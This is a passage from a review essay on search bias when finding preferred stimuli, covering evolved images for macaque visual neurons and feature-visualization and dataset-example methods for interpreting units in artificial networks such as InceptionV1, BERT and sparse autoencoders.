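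Ponce and colleagues then used the evolved images to predict responses to new photographs. They described every image by the activity it produced in a layer of AlexNet. For each evolved image, they picked the ten most similar photographs from a large collection, ten of middling similarity and ten of the least similar. The cells responded most strongly to the evolved images, then to the most similar, middling and least similar photographs, in that order. Each step down this order lowered the response by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes a second, depending on the monkey.

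The photographs played no part in the search, so this is a held-out prediction, and it shows that the evolved image is not just an oddity of the generator. But the prediction is coarse. For one cell that responded well to animals and people, the closest matches to the evolved image were cats, dogs and monkeys, and the farthest were places, straight-edged textures and objects with long, straight outlines. Someone who knew only that the cell responded to animals could have ranked these groups in much the same order.

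### Evolved images beside critical features and curved outlines

Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of generator in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, running about 250 searches at the border of V1 and V2, in V4 and in IT. They estimated the complexity of the evolved images by how much a computer could compress them and how many parts were needed to describe them. The images were moderately complex, which agrees well with Tanaka's account of critical features. The generator can also produce rough copies of whole photographs, so it did not force this result.

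Some of the evolved images in Ponce and colleagues' experiments would fit easily into a list of critical features. The images evolved for one site repeatedly showed a black dot on a tan background, just left of where the monkey was looking. Those for another showed a small black square. Others were more elaborate. A cell in posterior IT was tested on three different days, and each time the evolved image showed a brown object topped by a smaller round pink or brown region with several dark spots. Five of the ten photographs that drove the cell best showed the head and torso of a monkey. Some evolved images did not look like any object or part of one. For cells like the 28 in the 1984 survey whose effective objects had nothing obvious in common, an evolved image could show an effective stimulus that no word describes.

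Ponce and colleagues stress that the images usually contained intact objects with several features in a definite arrangement, which seems more complex than the features left by reduction. But the two methods err in opposite directions. Reduction removes whatever seems unnecessary for the cell's response, and may remove too much. An evolutionary search does not select against features that make no difference to the response, so the final image may contain much that the cell ignores. The cell's true preference may therefore lie between the critical feature and the evolved image.

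Earlier searches gave each silhouette or solid shape a single colour, so they could not have found a pink patch with dark spots on a brown body. Rose and colleagues report that searches in V1 and V2 often ended with black-and-white contours, while searches in IT produced features such as rounded pink outlines or red and yellow ones. Both sets of searches used the same generator, so the difference must come largely from the cells. But a pink patch in an evolved image does not prove that the cell's response depends on pink. An experimenter would have to test the cell with the same image in grey.

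Rose and colleagues also tested the sites with photographs and with artificial stimuli, including straight and curved stripes, curved outlines and spirals. In every area, the best photograph evoked a stronger response than the best artificial stimulus. The median advantage in V4 was 0.93 standard deviations in one monkey and 0.59 in the other, and in IT it was 1.25 and 1.07. Comparing the best of each group favours whichever group has more images, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the results support Pasupathy and Connor's warning that many V4 cells must respond best to something outside their set of shapes, though they do not show that the curvature tuning was wrong for those shapes.

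Older measurements of how well cells tolerate changes in a stimulus's size and position may need more correction. Ponce and colleagues showed three photographs and three evolved images at different positions, sizes and rotations, and checked whether the cells' responses ranked the images in the same order each time. The order was more stable for the photographs. If tolerance shrinks as a stimulus gets closer to what a cell prefers, tests with a less effective stimulus make the cell look more tolerant than it is. Tanaka's group measured tolerance with critical features, and if these fell short of the true maximum, the ranges of size and position the group reported may be too wide. Because Ponce and colleagues used two monkeys and six images per test, their results are a reason to repeat the older measurements rather than discard them.

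### Face cells and images that people don't call faces

A search that does not start from faces can also test whether "face cell" is a good name. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, took images evolved for 39 face-selective sites in central IT and 47 sites that responded less to faces than to other objects. They called a site face-selective if

(F − O) / (F + O) > 0.5,

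where F and O are its average responses to faces and to other objects, after subtracting the background rate. When both averages are positive, the response to faces must be more than three times as strong. On the whole, the evolved images drove these sites about as well as photographs of faces did.

The researchers then asked people what they saw. To control for the generator's painterly look, they made "stylised" versions of photographs, which are the closest copies the generator can produce.

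| Images | Answered that there was a face | Mean "faceness" rating (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of faces | 94 per cent | 4.9 |
| Stylised faces | 84 per cent | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face-selective sites | 19 per cent | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other sites | 11 per cent | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5 per cent | 1.2 |

One site fired 26 spikes a second above background in response to human faces, 18 to monkey faces and 64 to its evolved images. When people were asked to describe one of these images in a word, 19 per cent wrote "face" and 16 per cent "monkey". When asked to click on the mouth, people agreed much less about where it was in the evolved images than in photographs or stylised faces.

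Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that faces tend to have, and do not represent the concept of a face. This argument doesn't require the search to have found the best possible image, because a single non-face image that drives the cell as well as a face does is a sufficient counterexample. The weaker step is the claim that the image is not a face, because the neurons belonged to monkeys and the judges were people. Bardon and colleagues acknowledge that monkeys might see the images differently. The judges did recognise monkey faces in photographs, though, rating them at least 3.

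The name "face cell" is still a rough guide to how a cell will respond to pictures of ordinary things, since the firing of face-selective sites correlated with the faceness ratings across photographs, at 0.44 on average. It is a poor guide to how the cell will respond to evolved images. Kalfas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cells in a body patch.

### Bell curves and ramps

Kayaert and colleagues found that IT cells' responses rose steadily as shapes became more bent or tapered, which left open whether the cells have a peak further out or no peak at all. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, used evolved images as reference points in the space of the generator's codes and measured how neurons' responses changed around them. The neurons showed smooth, bell-shaped tuning. On this view, a classic tuning curve is one slice through a landscape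 with many more dimensions.

Wang and Ponce returned to the question with a different generator in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026). After each search, they changed the final code in small steps along 10 to 20 directions and recorded new responses. When the search had raised the firing rate strongly, 52 per cent of the curves that showed any tuning were bell-shaped and 12 per cent were ramps. When it had not, 25 per cent were bell-shaped and 36 per cent were ramps.

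A ramp can therefore mean that the cell's peak lies beyond the range of stimuli tested. This makes it more likely that some of the cells tested with bent rectangles had peaks outside the set, although nobody has extended the range for those cells to check. The contrast may also be partly due to noise, since a search is more likely to fail at a site with unreliable responses, where curves are harder to classify. A peak in the space of codes, like a peak in curvature, does not contradict DiMattina and Zhang's theorem, which concerns raw inputs.

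### What a second generator changes

Ponce and colleagues describe their method as avoiding assumptions about features or categories. It makes far fewer than a set of crescents and teardrops does, but people chose the photographs the network learned from, and the network also picked up biases unrelated to any neuron. In several of the evolved images, a patch with the same shape appeared right of centre. Ponce and colleagues traced this patch to a known fault of such networks, because it also appeared in simulated searches, so they could disregard it. A subtler bias, such as a tendency to make rounded blobs, would be much harder to notice.

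The most direct test is to run the same search with two generators. In 2026, Wang and Ponce compared a version of the earlier network with BigGAN, which was trained to produce realistic pictures of objects from 1,000 categories. The earlier network tends to produce textures and loose patterns, while BigGAN tends to produce an object even when none is needed. They ran both searches at once for the same site, mixing the images so that changes in the cell affected both equally. The table gives the number of searches that raised the firing rate significantly.

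| Area | Texture-like generator | BigGAN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

An experimenter using only BigGAN might have concluded that no image could be evolved to drive V1 cells strongly. In V4, even when the searches with both generators succeeded, the first generator's texture-like images evoked stronger responses. In posterior IT the two generators did equally well, but their images looked quite different as wholes. At one site, the first generator produced a brown curved surface, while BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass with the same curved edge in its neck. Both images evoked about the same firing rate. An experimenter who had seen only the BigGAN image might have concluded that the site was selective for birds.

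Wang and Ponce conclude that the cells respond to local features that different objects share, which is close to what Tanaka and colleagues proposed in 1991. Their individual examples support this more persuasively than their averages do. The similarity between images from the two generators, as computed by another network, averaged 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites, with a spread of about 0.08 in each group. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. Maps of which part of the image best predicted the response agreed somewhat better within sites (a median correlation of 0.13) than between them (0.004). This agreement is too weak to rule out that some cells respond to two unrelated features, and that each generator happens to make a different one well.

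The result also depended on when the experimenters counted spikes. In posterior IT, the texture-like images evoked more firing than the BigGAN images between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and less from 110 milliseconds onwards. Counting over the whole interval made the two look equal. An experimenter who stopped counting at 90 milliseconds would have found a preference for textures, so a definition of a preferred stimulus also has to include the counting window.

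Another check is to start the search from different codes, but a real neuron can rarely be recorded long enough for many runs. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) therefore tested the method on units of artificial networks instead of neurons. In IT, repeated searches at the same site produced images that shared some features and differed in others. Ponce and colleagues found that these images could be told apart from those of other sites about as well as the images of different artificial units could when the searches began from different random codes. But all the searches in IT began with grey textures, so their agreement is little evidence of what would happen if some began with, say, photographs of buildings.

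Some researchers don't use a generator. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, a study of human brain scans, fits a network to the responses of small volumes of cortex and then adjusts an image's pixels freely to maximize the predicted response. The stated reason is that naturalistic constraints may misrepresent the model. The images then depend on the model instead of a generator, and models also have biases.

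### A stronger stimulus or a better description

Ponce and colleagues compared the two kinds of search. For two sites, they fitted a model to responses to photographs, computed the images it predicted would drive the site most strongly, and showed these to the monkey along with the evolved images, 25 to 36 times each. The evolved images evoked stronger responses. The model had predicted responses to photographs reasonably well, but its predictions were too low for the evolved images and too high for the images computed from it.

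The model thus described these sites' responses to photographs better, while the evolutionary search was better at finding a strong stimulus, so both remained useful. An evolved image gives only one point on the response function. To describe the cell, an experimenter still has to remove parts of the image, as Tanaka did, or vary chosen dimensions, as Pasupathy and Connor did, but can now start from a stronger stimulus. Ponce and colleagues suggest using evolved images as a first step towards parametric tests.

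Two studies of face cells found response properties that a cell's best image may not reveal. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, experimenters tested cells with realistic pictures in which they had swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between monkeys. Most cells were tuned to local features and showed little selectivity for combinations of them. Swapping parts leaves their arrangement intact, so this result need not contradict the older finding that jumbling a face abolishes the response. A cell may need a face-like layout to respond, and then distinguish one monkey from another by the eyes alone. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, face cells also responded to a part of an image where the context, such as a body, implied that a face should be. A picture evolved to fill the receptive field with effective features would not reveal this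 effect of context.

Searching for the images that excite a cell most also does not reveal what suppresses it. The site in Bardon and colleagues' study that fired so strongly to its evolved images fell an average of 4 spikes a second below background when the monkey saw ordinary objects. An experimenter could reverse the selection and breed from the images that evoke the fewest spikes, but a firing rate cannot fall below zero. If a cell fires 5 spikes a second at rest, silencing it removes only 0.65 spikes from a 130-millisecond window, whereas an image that raises the rate by 64 spikes a second adds more than eight. A search for suppressive images would therefore need many more repetitions, or cells with a high resting rate.

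## Search bias in the interpretation of artificial networks

Suppressive images are much easier to find for a unit in an artificial network than for a neuron, because a computer can read the unit's total input before the network sets negative values to zero. Nick Cammarata and colleagues give an example in *Curve Detectors* from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One unit's total input averages about −200, and the unit is active in only 11 per cent of cases, but the computer can still rank the images that leave it silent by that input. People who interpret artificial networks have several such advantages over neurophysiologists. These advantages remove some of the old search biases, but others return in a new form.

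### Gradient ascent on an image

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the main search method, activation maximization. The computer starts from an image of random pixels and changes it step by step to raise a(x), the activation of the chosen unit:

new x = x + ε × (slope of a at x).

Here ε is a small step size, and the slope gives the rate at which the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter. For a unit with a = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the slope is always (3, 4), so a step with ε = 0.1 adds 0.3 to the first pixel and 0.4 to the second. Repeated steps could raise the activation without limit, so Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to keep its total power fixed. With a total power of 25, the search ends at (3, 4), as in the earlier example. For a unit in the first layer, the result is therefore a picture of the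 unit's weights. In deeper layers, the slope changes as the image changes, and the search can end at a local maximum.

Maximising the activation alone usually produces noise. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show an image that people cannot recognise as anything but that a network classifies as a bell pepper. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x) for images that look unnatural:

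x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)].

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 60 and a penalty of 30, and a smoother image has an activation of 40 and a penalty of 5. Subtracting the penalty leaves 30 for the noisy image and 35 for the smoother one, so the search returns the smoother image, which is easier for people to read but drives the unit less.

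### What a computer makes easy

A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, the input size of one widely studied network, contains 154,587 numbers. The computer calculates the slope for all of them in one backward pass through the network. A neurophysiologist who tested them one at a time would need almost 43 hours at one presentation a second, and noise would hide most of the differences. Because each step adjusts the whole image at once, the result also doesn't depend on the order in which features are deleted.

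An artificial unit does not fatigue, and the same input produces practically the same activation each time, so presenting each of 500 inputs once is enough to identify the one that activates the unit most. Researchers can also test almost any number of inputs. One study of a language model used 624,712 sentences, which would take more than a week to show to an animal at one per second.

In an artificial network, researchers can also record the responses of all the other units at the same time. Erhan and colleagues showed each unit's best image to the other units and found that most of the images were fairly specific to the unit they were made for. But according to Nguyen and colleagues' survey, an image made for the "hartebeest" unit is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. An experimenter recording from one cell with one electrode could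 not detect this kind of overlap.

However, the computer does not decide which inputs to search, where to start, which images count as legible or which units to study.

### One neuron, several datasets

Many researchers skip the optimisation and read the dataset inputs that most activate a unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this method on BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of a neuron and ranked the sentences in four collections of text by that activation.

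The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that most activated it began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In novels, they described people handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each group of sentences suggests a clear interpretation, but someone who read only one group would not have predicted the other two.

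Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and asked annotators to look for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without telling them which lists were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' top-ten lists and in 14 per cent of the random lists. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the 768 numbers. A clear pattern in the top ten is poor evidence that the network uses a unit to represent a concept, since arbitrary directions produce patterns about as often.

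The datasets were large enough, unlike the 14-object set. The smallest collection had 58,645 sentences, and a random sample of that many English sentences would miss a type that makes up one sentence in 10,000 only 0.3 per cent of the time. But each collection covers a narrow range of English, and BERT places similar sentences close together. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's numbers. The sentences at the extreme end of any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, whatever the direction means.

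Researchers need to rank each collection separately, because pooling the collections can hide the differences between them. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other, so a pooled top ten would contain nothing from the weaker collection.

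Some neurons do keep their meaning from one collection of sentences to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Chance would produce a steady trend in 1.7 per cent of cases, because 2 of the 120 possible orders are steady. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neuron and word showed such a trend, but only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four collections. That is still far above chance, which would be about one in 13 million if the collections were independent.

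*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses this problem. It studies neurons that promote a particular next word, which should be more consistent than most neurons, and takes its prompts from the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text. Each set of top prompts came from at least two of these kinds. This is a weak safeguard, and the researchers acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

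Photographs can mislead in the same way. Many of the images that most activate the InceptionV1 unit show clocks, so someone who saw only those images might call it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues also sampled images at random from the whole range of activations. As the activation fell, the images looked less like a curve in one particular orientation, and at the most negative values they contained curves facing a different way. The clocks activated the unit strongly because they have a round edge.

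Much current work concerns sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that re-describe a model's activity as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, unlike many neurons, but they still usually begin with the examples that activate a feature most. The viewer in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows these examples by default, though users can type their own text and see how a feature responds. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a language model reads an explanation of a feature and predicts which of two images activates it more. The explanations may include the images that activate the feature least. But the researchers train each autoencoder on the same dataset they use to test it, so a good score does not show that an explanation would hold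 for a different dataset.

### Starting points and facets

Gradient ascent moves a single image uphill, as Alopex did, so it can also end at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random images for each unit. They had trained their networks on handwritten digits or on natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels, and were surprised that most of the nine runs reached roughly the same pattern. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the units' activation really had one main peak. Nine runs cannot settle this, because if one random start in ten leads to a second peak, all nine will miss it 39 per cent of the time. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer agreed.

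In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) replaced the random starts with averages of real photographs. They applied the method first to the output units of a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of one class, such as bell peppers.
2. Describe each photograph by the activity it produces near the end of the network.
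3. Arrange the photographs on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together, and divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximization from each of the ten averages.

The results for the "bell pepper" unit included a single red pepper, several yellow ones and green ones on the plant. The "grocery store" unit responded to rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop seen from the car park. A single search would have shown only one of these kinds of image, or an odd mixture of them. For units inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated each unit most strongly. One unit that seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver also responded to whales and sharks.

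The method still depends on choices unrelated to the unit. It always produces ten images because Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten, so it does not reveal how many facets a unit has. The starting images come from a dataset, and a facet missing from that dataset is unlikely to appear. Different starting images can also lead to similar results. For one inner unit, searches that began with a white photocopier and with a truck both ended with a yellow dog. This could mean that the unit has one dominant peak, or that the slope towards the dog is steep enough to draw in searches that start closer to a smaller peak.

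In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimised several images at once and penalised them for being similar. For one unit, a single search had produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The more varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Photographs from the dataset that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. But the penalty can also add details unrelated to the unit, and Olah and colleagues report that eyes sometimes appeared for this reason. A survey by Nguyen and colleagues (2019) found that such methods had limited success, because someone has to decide how different the images must be and how to measure the difference.

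More recently, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximization to a network that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to video. For a region known to respond to faces, every run produced something face-like regardless of the starting image, but the details varied with that image. Even runs with identical starting images diverged because of small rounding differences in the graphics processor, and the run with the highest activation did not clearly produce the best face.

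The researchers recommend choosing the published image by eye instead of by activation. This is reasonable for illustrating a result that other evidence already supports, but it is a circular way to find out what a region prefers, because someone who expects a face will pick the most face-like image.

### What the prior contributes

The penalty, like the shape generator in a search with a real neuron, determines which images the search can reach. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a spectrum. At one end, an unrestricted search produces mostly noise that resembles no natural image. At the other end, researchers choose among real photographs, which contain many things that merely accompany the effective feature.

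Between these extremes, researchers can penalise fine detail, which removes noise but also sharp edges that the unit may respond to. They can also shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that the image builds up only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. If a unit responds only to a stripe at an exact angle, this procedure will make it look less selective than it is. The third option, a learned prior such as a generator trained on photographs, makes the most realistic images, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the prior.

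Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, had already tested this for a learned generator. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each. Half the classes contained ordinary photographs, and the rest contained photographs that had been cut into quarters and shuffled for the first network, recoloured for the second and blurred for the third. They used the same generator to visualise the output units of all three networks. Units trained on ordinary photographs mostly produced images of ordinary-looking objects, while the others produced cut-up, miscoloured or washed-out ones. The coherent shapes and natural colours in the first group therefore did not come from the generator alone.

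This is a strong control because the experimenters knew what each unit had learned, which neurophysiologists never know about a neuron. But it only covers changes that the generator can produce. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the generator did poorly with human and animal faces, and that its images got worse the more the network under study differed from the one used to train the generator. A blurred image may therefore reflect a poor match between generator and network rather than a vague preference.

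Ponce and colleagues' generator has the same design, so the same weakness with faces may help to explain why people rarely saw faces in the images evolved for face cells. The generator can draw a recognisable face given the right code, as Bardon and colleagues' stylised photographs showed. But if such codes are rare or hard to reach, a search may end with a mixture of face-like features even when the cell would respond at least as well to a proper face.

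Researchers also shape the results when they adjust their settings. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images, to get images that people could interpret. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was. Choosing settings for clarity therefore doesn't select for strong activation, and it may favour the kinds of picture that people already have names for.

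The standard tools have changed little. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the random transformations of Olah and colleagues, with an existing program's default settings, to visualise directions that stand for six named concepts, including cars and cats. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to the features of a sparse autoencoder, using random transformations and penalties for large pixel values and total variation. It says the transformations encourage meaningful patterns to emerge. This makes the images easier to interpret, but they look meaningful partly because of the method.

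*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases from outside the model. It surveys alternatives, including methods that adjust the prompt of a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic pictures. Its own method, EnergyDPS, is meant to show a unit's preference without loss. But a generator trained on pictures makes some images more readily than others, so replacing a hand-designed penalty with a learned one changes the bias but may not reduce it.

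### Which units get shown

A computer can run the same search on every unit, which no neurophysiologist could do. Olah and colleagues published an appendix with an image for every channel of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), so readers can check whether the examples in the main text are typical. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. For random directions, however, the researchers show only examples they picked by hand for being easy to interpret. They report that random directions often seem meaningful, but less often than single units. A reader who saw only the pictures would think that random directions are nearly always meaningful.

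Nguyen and colleagues' figure of facets in all eight layers likewise contains units that they "hand picked to showcase" variety. It shows that units with several facets exist, but not how common they are. When they compared their method with older ones, they used the classes from earlier papers. This kept them from choosing their own best results, but they still inherited the earlier researchers' choices.

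Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because artificial curves are easy to generate and the units lie close enough to the input for researchers to trace all their connections. They did much of the detailed work on one unit because a member of the team had to label more than 800 images by hand. These are good reasons for a case study, but neurophysiologists also had practical reasons for passing over some cells, and their samples were still unrepresentative.

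Random sampling is now feasible on a large scale for sparse autoencoders. For each combination of dataset and network, *From Activation to Intervention* draws 1,000 features at random and tests each with five pairs of images. Before the draw, the researchers remove features that are active too often, never or almost never, and those that respond more to backgrounds. The remaining features must also supply five suitable pairs. If an autoencoder has 10,000 features, 4,000 of them pass these filters, and 80 per cent of those have a good explanation, then 32 per cent of all the features are known to have one. Similarly, the share of V4 cells that fitted Pasupathy and Connor's function depends on whether one counts the cells they did not fully test.

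Other studies choose features for a purpose. *SALVE*, for example, visualises features it has already identified as dominant for a class of image, so it is unsurprising if they look like something from that class.

Sparse autoencoders also raise a problem that neurophysiologists did not have. A neuron exists before anyone records from it, but training creates an autoencoder's features, and another training run may create different ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by matching features between runs one to one. An autoencoder can reconstruct the model's activity well before its features become reproducible, and they become more reproducible as it trains on more data. Someone who explains a feature from a single run may therefore be explaining one that other runs would not produce, however many inputs they test.

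Which inputs activate a feature also depends on the other features in the set. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) discusses a case in which a mathematics feature does not activate on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at once, so it leaves out the general one. A researcher who looked only at the general feature's top examples would still conclude that it represents mathematics, and would not see that it fails to activate on the algebra text.

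### Borrowed or found again

Several of these problems resemble those of neurophysiology, but this does not show that anyone borrowed the solutions, because anyone who maximizes a complicated function step by step will encounter local maxima. A statement that an idea came from neurophysiology, or a citation to neurophysiology where a researcher uses the idea, is better evidence of borrowing. A missing citation is weaker evidence of independence, because people do not cite everything they know. "Independent" in the table therefore means only that the text gives another reason for the idea and does not cite neural recordings for it.

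| Lesson | Reason or source given | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look for a unit's preferred stimulus | Recordings from human neurons (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues) | Borrowed |
| Vary shapes along chosen dimensions | Experiments on biological neurons (Cammarata and colleagues) | Borrowed |
| Expect several kinds of effective stimulus | A human neuron and an artificial face unit (Nguyen and colleagues) | Partly borrowed |
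| Start the search from several points | The mathematics of optimisation (Erhan and colleagues) | Independent |
| Compare several datasets | Models that fail on new data (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | Independent |
| Ask what the prior contributed | Noise and unrealistic images (Olah and colleagues) | Independent |
| Count the units left out | None | Still patchy |
| Repeat the search with an unlike generator | None | Missing as a test of the unit |

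The human neuron in the table responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in costume, and to her printed name. Both 2016 papers cite this finding, and the one on generators says that such research inspired its search for preferred inputs. The 2019 survey presents activation maximization as the counterpart of Hubel and Wiesel's earlier work on the cat. Erhan and colleagues were more cautious in 2009. They compared their analysis of single units with what neuroscientists do and hoped to compare deep units with the visual cortex later, but they cited no recordings.

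The general aim has an acknowledged link to neurophysiology, but the warnings about search bias mostly do not. Erhan and colleagues, the two 2016 papers, Olah and colleagues, and Bolukbasi and colleagues cite none of the searches in macaque V4 or IT. Olah and colleagues' 19 references include no neurophysiology. By 2017, experimenters had been writing about limited stimulus sets for 45 years, but researchers working on artificial networks seem to have rediscovered the problem by encountering it in their own work.

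The study of curve detectors is the clearest case of a method borrowed from neurophysiology. Cammarata and colleagues write that experiments on curve-detecting biological neurons inspired their tests with artificial stimuli. They drew curves of varying orientation and curvature and measured the response to each combination. The best of these drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. To check that the units did not merely prefer edges at a certain angle, they also drew corners and gradually rounded them into curves. The responses rose as the corners became rounder.

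They could also vary the curves much more finely than an experimenter with half an hour of recording time could, and they found that tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the response dramatically. A coarser set of curves would have made the tuning look smoother than it is. As they acknowledge, the borrowed method still has the old limitation that nobody can systematically draw every possible shape.

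The last lesson in the table would be easy to adopt, since a computer could repeat Wang and Ponce's comparison of two generators for every unit in a network. Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey shows images that seven different priors produced for the same units, but it compares them by how natural their colours and shapes look. It does not identify the details that all seven share, which are the ones least likely to come from any one prior.

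## Stopping rules and checks in the interpretation of artificial networks

A search by activation maximization usually ends when further steps no longer raise the activation. A neuron's response may stop rising because of noise or fatigue, which don't affect an artificial unit. But even in an artificial unit, a plateau shows only that the optimiser has stopped finding better images. The image it found may be a local maximum, and even the best possible image is little evidence of how the unit responds to other images.

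Suppose two units each have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. The first computes 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ and the second computes 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so a search for the best and worst inputs gives the same result for both. But the input (1, 0) activates the first unit at 0.75 and the second at 0.25. Someone who knew only the extremes could not tell whether this input produces an activation in the upper or lower half of a unit's range.

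Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. Suppose we know a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them, and want to predict its response to a new input. If we guess the midpoint, our error is at most half the range. No other method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for monotonic functions, which include both units in the example. We can do better if we already know that the response changes only slowly as the input changes. A neurophysiologist would need to know the same thing to rule out a better untested stimulus. The proof concerns the worst case, so optimised images might still help people predict how units in trained networks respond.

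### Shortening inputs and repeating runs

The counterpart of Tanaka's reduction is to shorten an input while the unit stays active. EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose it activates on "stop" in the sentence "They told us they won't stop". Deleting one word at a time leaves "won't stop", and deleting either remaining word silences the feature. The result is minimal, but it would not lead a reader to expect a response to "don't stop". Reduction has the same problem with a cell that needs part A and either B or C.

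A computer can remove the effect of the order of deletions by testing every combination of words that deletion can leave, all 1,048,576 of them for a 20-word sentence. But deleting words can't turn "won't" into "don't", so the researcher also has to substitute words.

Repeated runs from different starting images correspond to the separate lineages in the neuron experiments. Researchers often show a set of nine optimised images for a unit, but the program makes these together under Olah and colleagues' penalty for similarity, so they are not separate runs. If all nine share a feature despite the penalty, that feature is probably important for activating the unit.

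Researchers can also use held-out prediction to check an interpretation of an artificial unit. They can ask people who have studied the images that activate the unit most strongly to predict its response to new ones, or ask a language model to predict the response from a written explanation.

### Asking people to predict a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked them to choose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs that strongly activated the channel. Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in a second one.

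Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a grey or coloured square, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The team recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also took the test.

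| Reference images | Correct choice of photograph (Borowski and colleagues) | Correct choice of covered copy (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 82 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Photographs | 92 per cent | 66 to 67 per cent |
| None | Close to 50 per cent | 60 per cent |

Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy in both tasks. If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of 67 per cent means that they know the answer in 34 per cent of trials and guess correctly in half of the rest. Without references, they know the answer in 20 per cent of trials. The synthetic images therefore helped only a little in the covering task, and no more than photographs did.

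In Borowski and colleagues' task, synthetic images clearly helped participants, but photographs helped more. Participants who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In the second experiment, participants who saw a single strongly activating image were right 64 per cent of the time if it was synthetic and 73 per cent if it was a photograph. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, the figures rose to 72 and 91 per cent. The experiment supports Yamane and colleagues' view that weak stimuli help to show where a response ends, although part of the gain came from seeing more images.

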